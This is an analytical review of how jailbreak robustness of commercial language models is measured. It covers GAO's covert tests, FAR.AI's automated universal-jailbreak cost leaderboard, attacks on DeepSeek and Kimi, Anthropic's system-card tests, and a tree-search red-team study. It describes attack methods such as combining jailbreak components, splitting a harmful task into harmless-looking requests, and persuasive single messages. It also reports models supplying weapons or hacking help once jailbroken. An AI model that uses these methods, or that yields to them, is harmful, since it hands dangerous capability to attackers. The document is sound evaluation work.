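| Hacking, synthetic | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The smaller models did at least as well as Sol in every row. Sol also scored slightly lower than the less capable GPT-5.5 (95.8%) on severe biological requests. The differences are tiny, OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, and the tests don't include an attacker who adapts to refusals. Still, these results make it hard to argue that greater capability automatically brings more refusals.

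The best evidence that capability itself makes models more robust is the effect of reasoning, which is a form of capability. Turning reasoning on halved Grok's multi-turn jailbreak success rate in Cisco's tests, though it hardly helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Gray Swan's competition. GPT-6 Astra is another possible example, since it is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to OpenAI, significantly more robust to jailbreaks, including over longer tasks. But OpenAI credits new training techniques for robustness, so Astra is better evidence for the effect of that training than for the effect of capability.

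Greater capability can make a system easier to attack. The institute points out that if a model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read, an attacker can use it to communicate with the model undetected. Developers then have to improve the monitor just to keep the system as safe as before.

The next generation of models seems unlikely to become resistant to jailbreaks without deliberate work by developers. Greater capability probably helps, for example by letting developers train a model to reason about their rules, but resistance depends mainly on whether they do this work.

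### Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as an ordinary customer (*Artificial Intelligence*, GAO-27-108814). In less than 12 hours each, all four produced feasible information for planning and carrying out an attack, two with explosives and two on the electrical grid.

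Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's testers got around them with common techniques. The testers then checked the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, a more demanding standard than most academic studies apply. GAO adds that the platforms combined existing information into workable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

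GAO's 12 hours and AISI's seven measure different things. GAO timed how long testers took to produce a complete plan for one scenario using known techniques, while AISI times an expert's search for a new method that works across a whole domain. The 12 hours are also only an upper limit, so a platform could have taken much less, and GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

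GAO's results can't be used to rank the developers. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random and labelled them A to D in the results. GAO's summary doesn't link any result to a named chatbot. GAO ran no earlier round with older models, so the tests also can't show whether resistance has changed.

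These tests provide a check on tests by specialists. Testers using common techniques got past the safeguards on four leading companies' live products within hours, even though the companies were suspending accounts. Neither scenario involved biology, the most heavily defended domain, so the result agrees with AISI's finding that safeguards are much weaker elsewhere. The threat of a ban did not stop these determined users, although bans may have slowed them down. GAO had already warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, and the new tests show roughly how long it takes to get past the safeguards.

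### Bounty hours on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has reported many more hours of effort. In its first bounty programme for Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would make Claude answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public. About 340 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and one found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of testing on the newer Constitutional Classifiers++ produced no universal jailbreak.

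The 3,000 bounty hours aren't directly comparable with the seven hours that AISI's expert needed, because bounty totals add up the time of many people who were mostly working separately and repeating each other's failures. A company could double its total by attracting twice as many beginners. The average participant spent about 16 hours in the first programme and 11 in the second. Many were presumably less skilled than AISI's specialists, and they couldn't see inside the safeguards.

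The three programmes don't show a trend either. If the chance of success per hour were constant, no successes in 3,000 hours would be compatible with any rate up to about one per 1,000 hours, and none in 1,700 hours with any rate up to about one per 570 hours. The public test's rate of one success in 3,700 hours is within both limits, so the three versions could have been equally hard to break or quite different in difficulty.

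Expert hours are better evidence of what a well-resourced group could do, while bounty hours are better evidence that casual attackers will usually fail. Expert hours are only useful in this way if people do most of the searching, which may be changing. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program can do the search, expert hours depend on how much of the work the expert hands over, so the cost of running the program becomes the more natural measure.

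## The cost of finding a jailbreak: FAR.AI's tests

When a program searches for jailbreaks, the cost of finding one is mostly the cost of running the program. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated this cost for four leading models by running the same automated attacks on each. Finding one universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost at least $14,000, which is at least 240 times its estimate for Grok 4.5.

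### How FAR.AI searched

Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random, plus 500 that one experienced specialist assembled by hand.

The 360 harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half ask for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and the other half make the harmful purpose clear. Running every attack on every request would have required too many resources, so each attack had to pass three rounds in a domain. It had to succeed on four of eight requests, then on half of another 24, and finally on at least three quarters of all 72.

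| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 hand-built attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

More than three quarters of the specialist's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain. An attacker with that experience would hardly need to search, so the $58 figure applies to a low-effort attacker.

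A reply counted as a success only if it complied, addressed the attacker's actual goal and contained enough of the harmful points on a checklist for that request. Simpler scoring no longer works because a model trained to give safe answers may seem to comply at first and then offer nothing dangerous, as the host explains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave.

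The automated judge undercounted successes. Compared with FAR.AI staff on 600 replies, it counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes. In biology it missed a third. If that rate held for every attack, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. Ten attacks on an earlier Grok model cleared the bar in biology, so the judge evidently missed fewer successes for some attacks. Still, a result of zero in biology is weaker evidence of security than a result of zero in hacking, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

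### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI calculated the headline figure by dividing what it spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attack counted if it was universal in just one domain, and FAR.AI found none for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore overstates the result when it says $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". For hacking alone, the cost on Grok was $24.

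A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be confident that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, then runs a full test of 103 if at least half succeed. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R,

where c is the average price of one try, s is the share of candidates that pass the short test and N is the number of candidates. W adds up each candidate's chance of passing both tests, so N / W is roughly how many candidates the attacker must work through. R is a correction for near-copies, because ten versions of one idea expose only one weakness. It equals 1 when the successful attacks are all distinct and rises as they overlap. Take invented values of $0.05 per try, 10% of candidates passing the short test, N = 1,000, W = 20 and R = 2. The attacker would then expect to spend about $88.

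The results depend heavily on the choice of cost model. The second and third rows below show the range across the four domains other than biology, and the last column is the $14,000 or $14,200 bound divided by Grok's cost.

| Cost model | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimum gap from Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | 240-fold |
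| Short test, then full test | $102–206 | $307–581 | Over $14,200 | 69- to 139-fold |
| Full test on every candidate | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 | Over $14,200 | 15- to 20-fold |

Grok is the cheapest model to break in every version, followed by Gemini. The order of domains within a model is less consistent. Hacking is Grok's cheapest domain when FAR.AI divides spending by jailbreaks found, but its most expensive in the other two rows, perhaps because many of the successful hacking attacks were near-copies.

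Dollar costs also depend on what the developer charges for using the model. If a company halved its prices, jailbreaking its model would cost half as much even if the safeguards stayed the same. This could distort comparisons between model generations. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring an attack by the computation it needs, which would at least remove the effect of pricing.

Neither unit measures how much damage a jailbreak could do, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. It would be useful to add the cost of finding a jailbreak to such a grade, but not to replace the grade with it.

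### The $14,000 lower bound

If no candidate succeeds, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set W to 3, because a search expected to produce three successes has only about a 5% chance of producing none. For 1,000 random attacks, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks on Claude or GPT, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million.

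The bound is $14,200 wherever the search failed, including for biology on Grok and Gemini. It reflects the size of the search, so it can't show whether Claude is harder to break than GPT. A model that barely withstood the attacks would get the same figure as one that easily withstood them.

The published bound may also be too high for an attacker who uses the short test, because it is the same with and without that test. Such an attacker would drop a hopeless candidate after eight tries instead of 103. If almost every candidate failed the short test, the formula would give a bound of about $1,100, and the minimum gap from Grok would shrink to 5- to 11-fold.

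The counts of successful attacks don't depend on these assumptions about cost. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and none on Claude or GPT. Finding none is compatible with an expected number of up to three, so working attacks were at least about 21 times as common on Grok. For the hand-built attacks, the comparison is 385 against at most three, a gap of nearly 130-fold. FAR.AI's claim of a gap of more than a hundredfold looks reasonable for attacks like the specialist's, but the random search alone doesn't establish it.

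### Fixed attacks with little conversation

Each attack was a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. Only six of the 67 components were follow-ups. FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks because searching against a live model is expensive, but plans to include them in later versions.

The leaderboard therefore doesn't provide a multi-turn success rate, and a high cost here doesn't show that a model would resist a patient attacker in conversation. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. For example, the UK institute's experts got past GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round of their tests.

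Cisco's tests give some reason to think the ranking would also hold in multi-turn conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, older models from the same two developers, had the highest multi-turn success rates in its May study. But about a quarter of Cisco's multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, so OpenAI's lead may be smaller when the attacker can respond.

### Successive models on the leaderboard

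FAR.AI also tried the same attacks and requests on the previous models from three of the four developers. It found no universal jailbreak on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. The test wasn't hard enough to show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become somewhat more or less resistant.

The hand-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more overall. The judge probably missed some successes in biology, but the same judge scored both models, so the drop is still a sign of progress, though apparently only in that domain.

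A new release from xAI didn't close the gap between developers. These three pairs don't show that the gap is widening in general, because in two of them both the older and the newer model are at the test's limit. Google had only one model in the test.

### DeepSeek and Kimi

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through the developer's own service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request when asked directly. Three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time across the domains tested, which included biological weapons, hacking and terrorism. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of an attacker's time. While jailbroken, the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

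Someone had already shared the quickest attack on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro every time without any change. This is unusually direct evidence about two successive models, because the attack was identical and the weakness was already known. DeepSeek could have retrained the new model against the attack or blocked it on its own service, but evidently did neither successfully. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't fix their copies, so any weakness present at release remains in them.

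Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, performed much the same in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under attack. The same class of attack had worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro six months earlier. FAR.AI's figures don't include the same attack on an earlier Kimi model, so they can't show whether Kimi's resistance changed. NIST tested the earlier Kimi K3 with the UK institute and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits for software flaws.

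*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the model's training because it didn't want to release weights that would advance the most dangerous hacking abilities. This could make a successful jailbreak less useful without lowering the success rate. For an open-weight model, it may be a more durable defence than refusal training, since users can strip out refusals but would have to teach the model the missing skills.

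FAR.AI has tested other models since July, but not with the leaderboard's method. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Qoder's Cyber Safeguards*, used an adaptive attack on a coding tool running recent Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi models. Depending on the model, 27 to 30 of the 30 malicious hacking requests succeeded. Neither this test nor the one on Kimi produced a dollar figure comparable with the July results.

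### Whether the gap reflects investment

FAR.AI attributes the gap to how much work developers put into their safeguards. The best defences it tested followed more than a year of repeated improvement. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues say that both companies' current safeguards are still imperfect but have held up much better in tests by FAR.AI and others than those of their earlier models. Gleave until recently doubted that anyone could build effective defences, so the change of mind is some evidence that safeguards have improved.

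Comparing domains within one model gives better evidence, because the model's general capability is the same in each. FAR.AI sent every request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the developer's interface blocked it before the model could answer. The ranges cover the two sets of requests.

| Subject of the requests | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
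| Chemical | 39% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 100% |
| Biological | 81–83% | 97–100% | 81–100% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3–8% | 0% | 3–20% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 6–11% | 100% |
| Hacking | 0% | 0% | 81–94% | 100% |

Gemini and Grok blocked most requests only in biology, the one domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either. Google and xAI can evidently build strong safeguards where they choose to. But blocking only partly explains the results. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the chemical attacks with almost no blocking of this kind, while Grok blocked 39% of chemical requests and was still jailbroken.

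FAR.AI turned this argument into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably get usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. Developers can meet it with defences that competitors have described publicly and already use. A model that fails is therefore less secure than it could be, though a model that passes may still be insecure. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail, and FAR.AI found no failure in the other two.

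The investment explanation is plausible, but FAR.AI didn't measure what any developer spent. Four developers are also too few to separate the effect of spending from that of other differences, such as how many harmless requests a company is willing to block. Claude's interface blocked every harmful request in the table, but the test included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure how often the interface blocks those too.

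The results also come from one toolkit, built largely from public material. Developers with large security teams probably watch the same sources, so their lead could be smaller against unpublished attacks. FAR.AI held some attacks back, which keeps developers from training against them, but it is unknown whether Claude and GPT would have withstood those too.

Another ranking shows how much the choice of test can matter. In May 2026, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65.35, where a higher score means better resistance to standard attacks (CalypsoAI, 2025). That was well below many other models, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5. F5 Labs' newer ranking puts Grok 4.7 third, with 93.31. Grok 4.7 is newer than the models FAR.AI tested, so xAI may have improved its safeguards since July, but only a rerun of FAR.AI's attacks could show whether the cost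 of breaking Grok has risen.

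## What developers report from one model to the next

Developers can test a model before release, with and without its filters, while outside testers such as FAR.AI usually have to wait until it is on sale. Developers publish some of their results in system cards, and Anthropic's allow the clearest comparison between generations. Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5.1 all scored about the same on its multi-turn tests, although the margins of error are wide. An independent study that used other kinds of attack found larger changes, with Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, Fable 5.

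### How Anthropic scores a conversation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes multi-turn tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the messages of a simulated user. Anthropic's policy experts describe the user's persona, aims and tactics for each test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same procedure, also with Opus 4.6, so the attacker model did not change between the two. Opus 4.6 may be a less aggressive attacker than the uncensored models that some outside testers use, unless Anthropic removed its refusal training.

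Anthropic reports an "appropriate response rate", the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives something close to an attack success rate under the looser rule, which counts an attack as successful if any reply is harmful. Each risk area has its own scoring rules, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

An inappropriate reply isn't always a jailbreak. In the self-harm tests, Anthropic's reviewers objected to replies that validated a user's fears about seeking help, even when the same replies discouraged self-harm. A 40% failure rate in those tests therefore doesn't mean that 40% of attackers obtained forbidden help. The child safety and election tests are closer to jailbreak tests in the usual sense.

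### Six Claude models on the same tests

The table combines figures from the two cards and uses the newer one where they differ. "Bare model" means the model as developers access it through the programming interface, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model before the user's first message). Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer chatbot, which doesn't offer Mythos 5. Neither column includes the effects of the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for customers.

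| Model | Child safety, bare model | Child safety, claude.ai | Self-harm, bare model | Self-harm, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 89% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 | 61% ± 10 | 85% ± 7 |
| Mythos 5 | 89% ± 5 | – | 54% ± 14 | – |
| Fable 5 | 88% ± 5 | 98% ± 2 | 58% ± 14 | 100% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 | 63% ± 10 | 90% ± 6 |
| Opus 5 | 86% ± 4 | 99% ± 2 | 69% ± 9 | 90% ± 9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 84% ± 6 | 100% | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 |

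Two pairs each compare successive models in the same line. The bare model's rate fell by 3 points on child safety and rose by 8 on self-harm from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. It fell by 4 points on child safety and rose by 2 on self-harm from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. None of these changes is larger than its margin of error, which ranges from 5 points for the Opus change on child safety to about 20 for the Fable change on self-harm. Opus 4.8 scored 90% on election tests, and Opus 5 scored 91%.

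The table also provides a check on noise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. These tests leave out the extra safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should score the same. They differ by 4 points on self-harm and by 5 on elections (88% and 93%), which is as much as most of the changes between generations.

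The samples are small. Anthropic states that the election test has 120 conversations. If those conversations are independent, a rate of 88% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, which matches the margin Anthropic reports for Fable 5. By the same calculation, Fable 5.1's 14-point margin for self-harm implies only about 50 conversations. Anthropic would need about 350 conversations per model to reliably detect a rise from 60% to 70%.

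The system prompt has a much larger effect than the change from one model to the next. It raised Fable 5.1's self-harm score from 60% to 94% and its child safety score from 84% to 100%. Businesses that build on the model without this prompt get this protection only if they write similar instructions, as Anthropic encourages them to do.

A system prompt can also change after release. On Anthropic's single-turn tests, Fable 5's harmless response rate on claude.ai was 98.51% in the July card and 99.54% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. But Fable 5's bare-model rate was 96.94% in both cards, and the claude.ai rates for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 didn't change either, so a revised prompt for Fable 5 seems a likelier cause. The September card lists Fable 5.1 at 99.53%, almost the same as Fable 5, but comparing that figure with July's for Fable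 5 would suggest that the new model had cut failures by two thirds.

The bare models have become slightly less strict on single messages. The harmless response rate was 97.46% for Opus 4.8, 96.94% for Fable 5, 96.34% for Opus 5 and 94.67% for Fable 5.1. The failure rate rose from about 3.1% for Fable 5 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1, well outside the margins of error. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail as harm reduction. Anthropic deliberately grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

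Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, did worse than Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. It sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. The reviewers considered the two models comparable overall, and these weaknesses were smaller on claude.ai.

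Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so the September results already describe the previous generation.

### Where the series breaks

Anthropic has published multi-turn tests for longer than this table covers. Anthropic had a section on them in its November 2025 card for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic still had one in May 2026. Changes to the tests make it hard to join these cards into one series:

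| Card | Change |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | New, harder safeguard tests |
| Opus 4.7 | New single-turn election test |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Updated conversations on tracking and surveillance |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | New multi-turn election test |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | New influence operations test in place of the old one, and a revised automated attacker |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 announced harder tests, but they don't help much with multi-turn conversations. Another February card from Anthropic lists them as experimental, under single-turn evaluations. The change Anthropic made in June with Sonnet 5 affects surveillance, one of the areas where Mythos 5.1 later did worse, so surveillance scores can't be traced back before June.

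The influence operations test changed the most. The new version has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. It includes subtler manipulation that looks like ordinary work, such as editing copy or sorting posts, and it counts partial help as harmful even if the model stops before finishing. An unchanged model could therefore score lower on the new test than on the old one.

Anthropic handled the election test better. It ran the new conversations internally for a couple of launches before publishing any results, so the July card could give scores for five models at once, ranging from 88% to 93%. The test has only 12 scenarios, each run ten times, and conversations from the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the margin of error for the 120 conversations would grow from about 6 points to 11.

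Some older tests can no longer show improvement because recent models already get the top score. Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all scored 100% on harmful single-turn requests about child safety. The test can still show a decline, and Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower, at 99.90%. Scores on the multi-turn version can still rise for the bare model, but hardly at all on claude.ai.

The definition of a jailbreak has also changed. Fable 5's safeguards blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic allowed them from Opus 5 onwards because they mostly help defenders. An answer that counted as a successful attack on Fable 5 could therefore be a permitted response on Fable 5.1.

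### Tests of the whole system

For hacking, Anthropic also tests its models with their safeguards switched on. The attacker is a language model without safeguards, which Anthropic instructs to act like a human tester. It can make up to 400 calls, it learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message. The attacker succeeds if it achieves a concrete goal in a sealed environment, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether it did.

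This design combines a long conversation with many retries, and few published tests give an attacker as much freedom. Outsiders would struggle to copy it, partly because a developer would probably ban an account that behaved this way.

In September, Anthropic dropped two tasks from the test, added seven, moved to a newer grading model and settled on eight runs per model. Any of these changes could have shifted the success rate, so Anthropic reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. In July, it had reported that Opus 5 was also comparable to Fable 5, with a very low attack success rate. At such low rates, the test can detect a severe decline in safeguards but is less able to detect further improvement.

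Contractors also attacked the full system. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on an early version of Opus 5, which Anthropic considers representative, and completed one task, with prompts that Anthropic didn't expect to work elsewhere. The firm spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed these and decided that one was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had divided a task into requests that each looked harmless and that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of the ten produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model.

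A success rate per conversation would miss all four, because Fable 5.1 never received the overall aim. Anthropic argues that less capable models could probably have supplied the same pieces. That may well be right, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and a stricter reviewer might have counted some of the ten as successes.

Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 100 queries with both legitimate and harmful uses, and on none of 100 harmful queries. Zero successes in 100 queries is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%. Gray Swan had tested Opus 5 on a different set of tasks, making 150 attempts at each without success, so the two results can't show a trend.

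### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 allows one comparison with an earlier model, though the comparison covers single requests rather than conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.5 points lower than GPT-5.5 on severe biological risks. That difference would be statistically significant by the usual test only if OpenAI had tested each model on about 1,600 requests or more.

OpenAI's cards are more informative about attacks by outsiders, such as the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw no improvement in OpenAI's published GPT-5.5 results on mental health and self-harm, and objected that they measure only whether a reply broke the rules, not whether it helped the user. Anthropic's reviewers also consider whether a reply helped, which is another reason not to compare the two companies' self-harm scores.

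Google's results are harder to use. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google described its tests of Gemini 3 Pro but withheld many of the results. For xAI, the most direct evidence on successive models comes from outside tests by FAR.AI, which found a clear improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 only in biology.

Even a complete set of cards from all four developers couldn't show which company's models resist jailbreaks best, because each developer writes its own requests and scoring rules. Anthropic's multi-turn tables also include only Claude models. Only outside rankings compare rival models on the same test. The cards could still show whether each company's models are getting better or worse at resisting, provided the company reruns every new test on its older models.

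### An independent test of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in June, and later added Fable 5.1. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from child abuse and malware to copyright and financial advice. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks.

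All three models faced two kinds of attack. In the first, a tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a request, keeps the ones that get the most promising replies and develops them further, for up to three rounds. With Franco's settings, one attempt could involve up to 36 prompts. In the second, the attacker sends a single message that presents the request persuasively. The target model sees each prompt separately rather than as part of a growing conversation, so neither attack is a multi-turn jailbreak.

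| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that received a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive message, counting only replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are successive models in one line, and the jailbreak success rate rose from 2.72% on Fable 5 to 8.19% on Fable 5.1. With more than 15,000 attempts per model, that rise is too large to be due to chance.

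Part of the rise reflects how often the models replied. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came largely from declining to answer. Comparing only the attempts that got a reply is somewhat unfair to Fable 5, since it may have declined the most dangerous requests and answered milder ones. An attacker who gets no reply has still failed, so the rates over all attempts are better for judging misuse.

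For persuasive messages, the success rate among replies alone was still almost 14 times as high on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, so the difference in replies doesn't explain the result.

A change of attacker might explain the gap. Franco used a version of Qwen3-32B to attack the first two models and a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B to attack Fable 5.1. If the newer attacker writes more persuasive messages, the success rate would rise even against an unchanged target. Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this accounts for the whole gap: a stronger attacker should have raised both families' rates by similar amounts, it shouldn't have made any category safer, and the two attackers are similar in size and origin.

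The first two reasons are weaker than they look. An attacker's writing skill may matter most when it can send only one message, because a search gives a clumsy attacker more chances. On the second reason, the success rate for child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5% with tree search but rose from 0.1% to 4.6% with persuasive messages, so the combined child safety rate barely changed. The attacking model may also have overlooked some successes in the tree search on Fable 5.1, because it scored the replies itself, whereas a separate model scored them in the other tests.

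Franco accepts that the direction of the change is more reliable than its size, and that running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter. Anthropic's own results support the direction: its single-turn tests also found more failures in Fable 5.1, and its reviewers noticed the same weakness to harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones. The decline in resistance was probably real, but smaller than the eighteenfold difference in Franco's raw figures for persuasive messages. Franco also didn't try to reproduce the full set of production safeguards, so the decline applies to the model without them.

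### From three judges to five

Franco also changed the judges. In the first version of the study, an attack succeeded if two of three language models rated the reply harmful. One of the three rated 99% to 100% of the replies it judged harmful, so in practice one vote from either of the others was enough. The revised version uses five judges and requires four votes.

Most of the figures fell, although the models and their replies had not changed. For the two families of attack combined, the rate fell from 7.59% to 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and from 3.32% to 2.72% for Fable 5. But in a third family, which repeatedly refines one prompt and which Franco only partly ran on Fable 5, confirmed successes on that model rose from 162 to 177. A stricter vote among the same judges could not have added successes, so the results depended on the choice of judges as well as the number of votes.

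Franco also published the combined rates for every possible threshold in the new panel:

| Votes required | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.45% | 9.91% | 10.39% |
| Two | 4.13% | 9.75% | 9.91% |
| Three | 3.53% | 9.35% | 8.68% |
| Four | 2.72% | 8.19% | 5.76% |
| All five | 0.82% | 4.11% | 1.37% |

Fable 5 resists best at every threshold, so Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor regardless of how strict the panel is. Opus 4.8 has a higher jailbreak success rate than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but a lower rate if the rule requires three or more.

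The absolute rates are less certain than the order of the two Fable models. The five judges saw only replies that an automated scorer had flagged, so they couldn't recover successes that the scorer missed. The most lenient judge confirmed 66.5% of the flagged replies and the strictest 20.0%. About a fifth of the confirmed replies began with something like a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Franco read a small sample of these and agreed with the judges, but correcting the rates for judges' errors would take a much larger set of human verdicts. The institute's online summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, gives the three-judge figures, including 11.5% for tree search on Opus 4.8. The revised study has 8.5%, and a reader could easily mistake the change of judges for an improvement in the model.

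## Differences in requests, attackers and systems tested

Franco used different attacking models to test Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which made it hard to tell how much of the rise in successful attacks came from Anthropic's new model. Most pairs of published success rates come from tests that differ in more than the attacking model. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft worked out when it makes sense to compare two success rates.

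### Two conditions for a comparison

A tester who gets past a model on 40 of 100 requests usually wants to claim something wider, about how the model would respond to other requests of the same kind. The observed 40% is an estimate of that wider quantity. To define the quantity, the tester has to specify a threat model with three parts:

- s, the standard for success, as a fully informed expert would apply it;
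- D, the distribution of harmful requests, meaning which requests count and how much weight each kind gets;
- C, the conditions, including the attacker's resources, knowledge and limits.

If P is a request drawn from D and L(P) is the system's reply, the true probability of success with one try is

α₁ = Pr[s(L(P), P) = 1].

With K tries at each request, it is

α_K = Pr[s(L_k(P), P) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to K],

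where L_k(P) is the k-th reply. A published success rate estimates a quantity of this kind.

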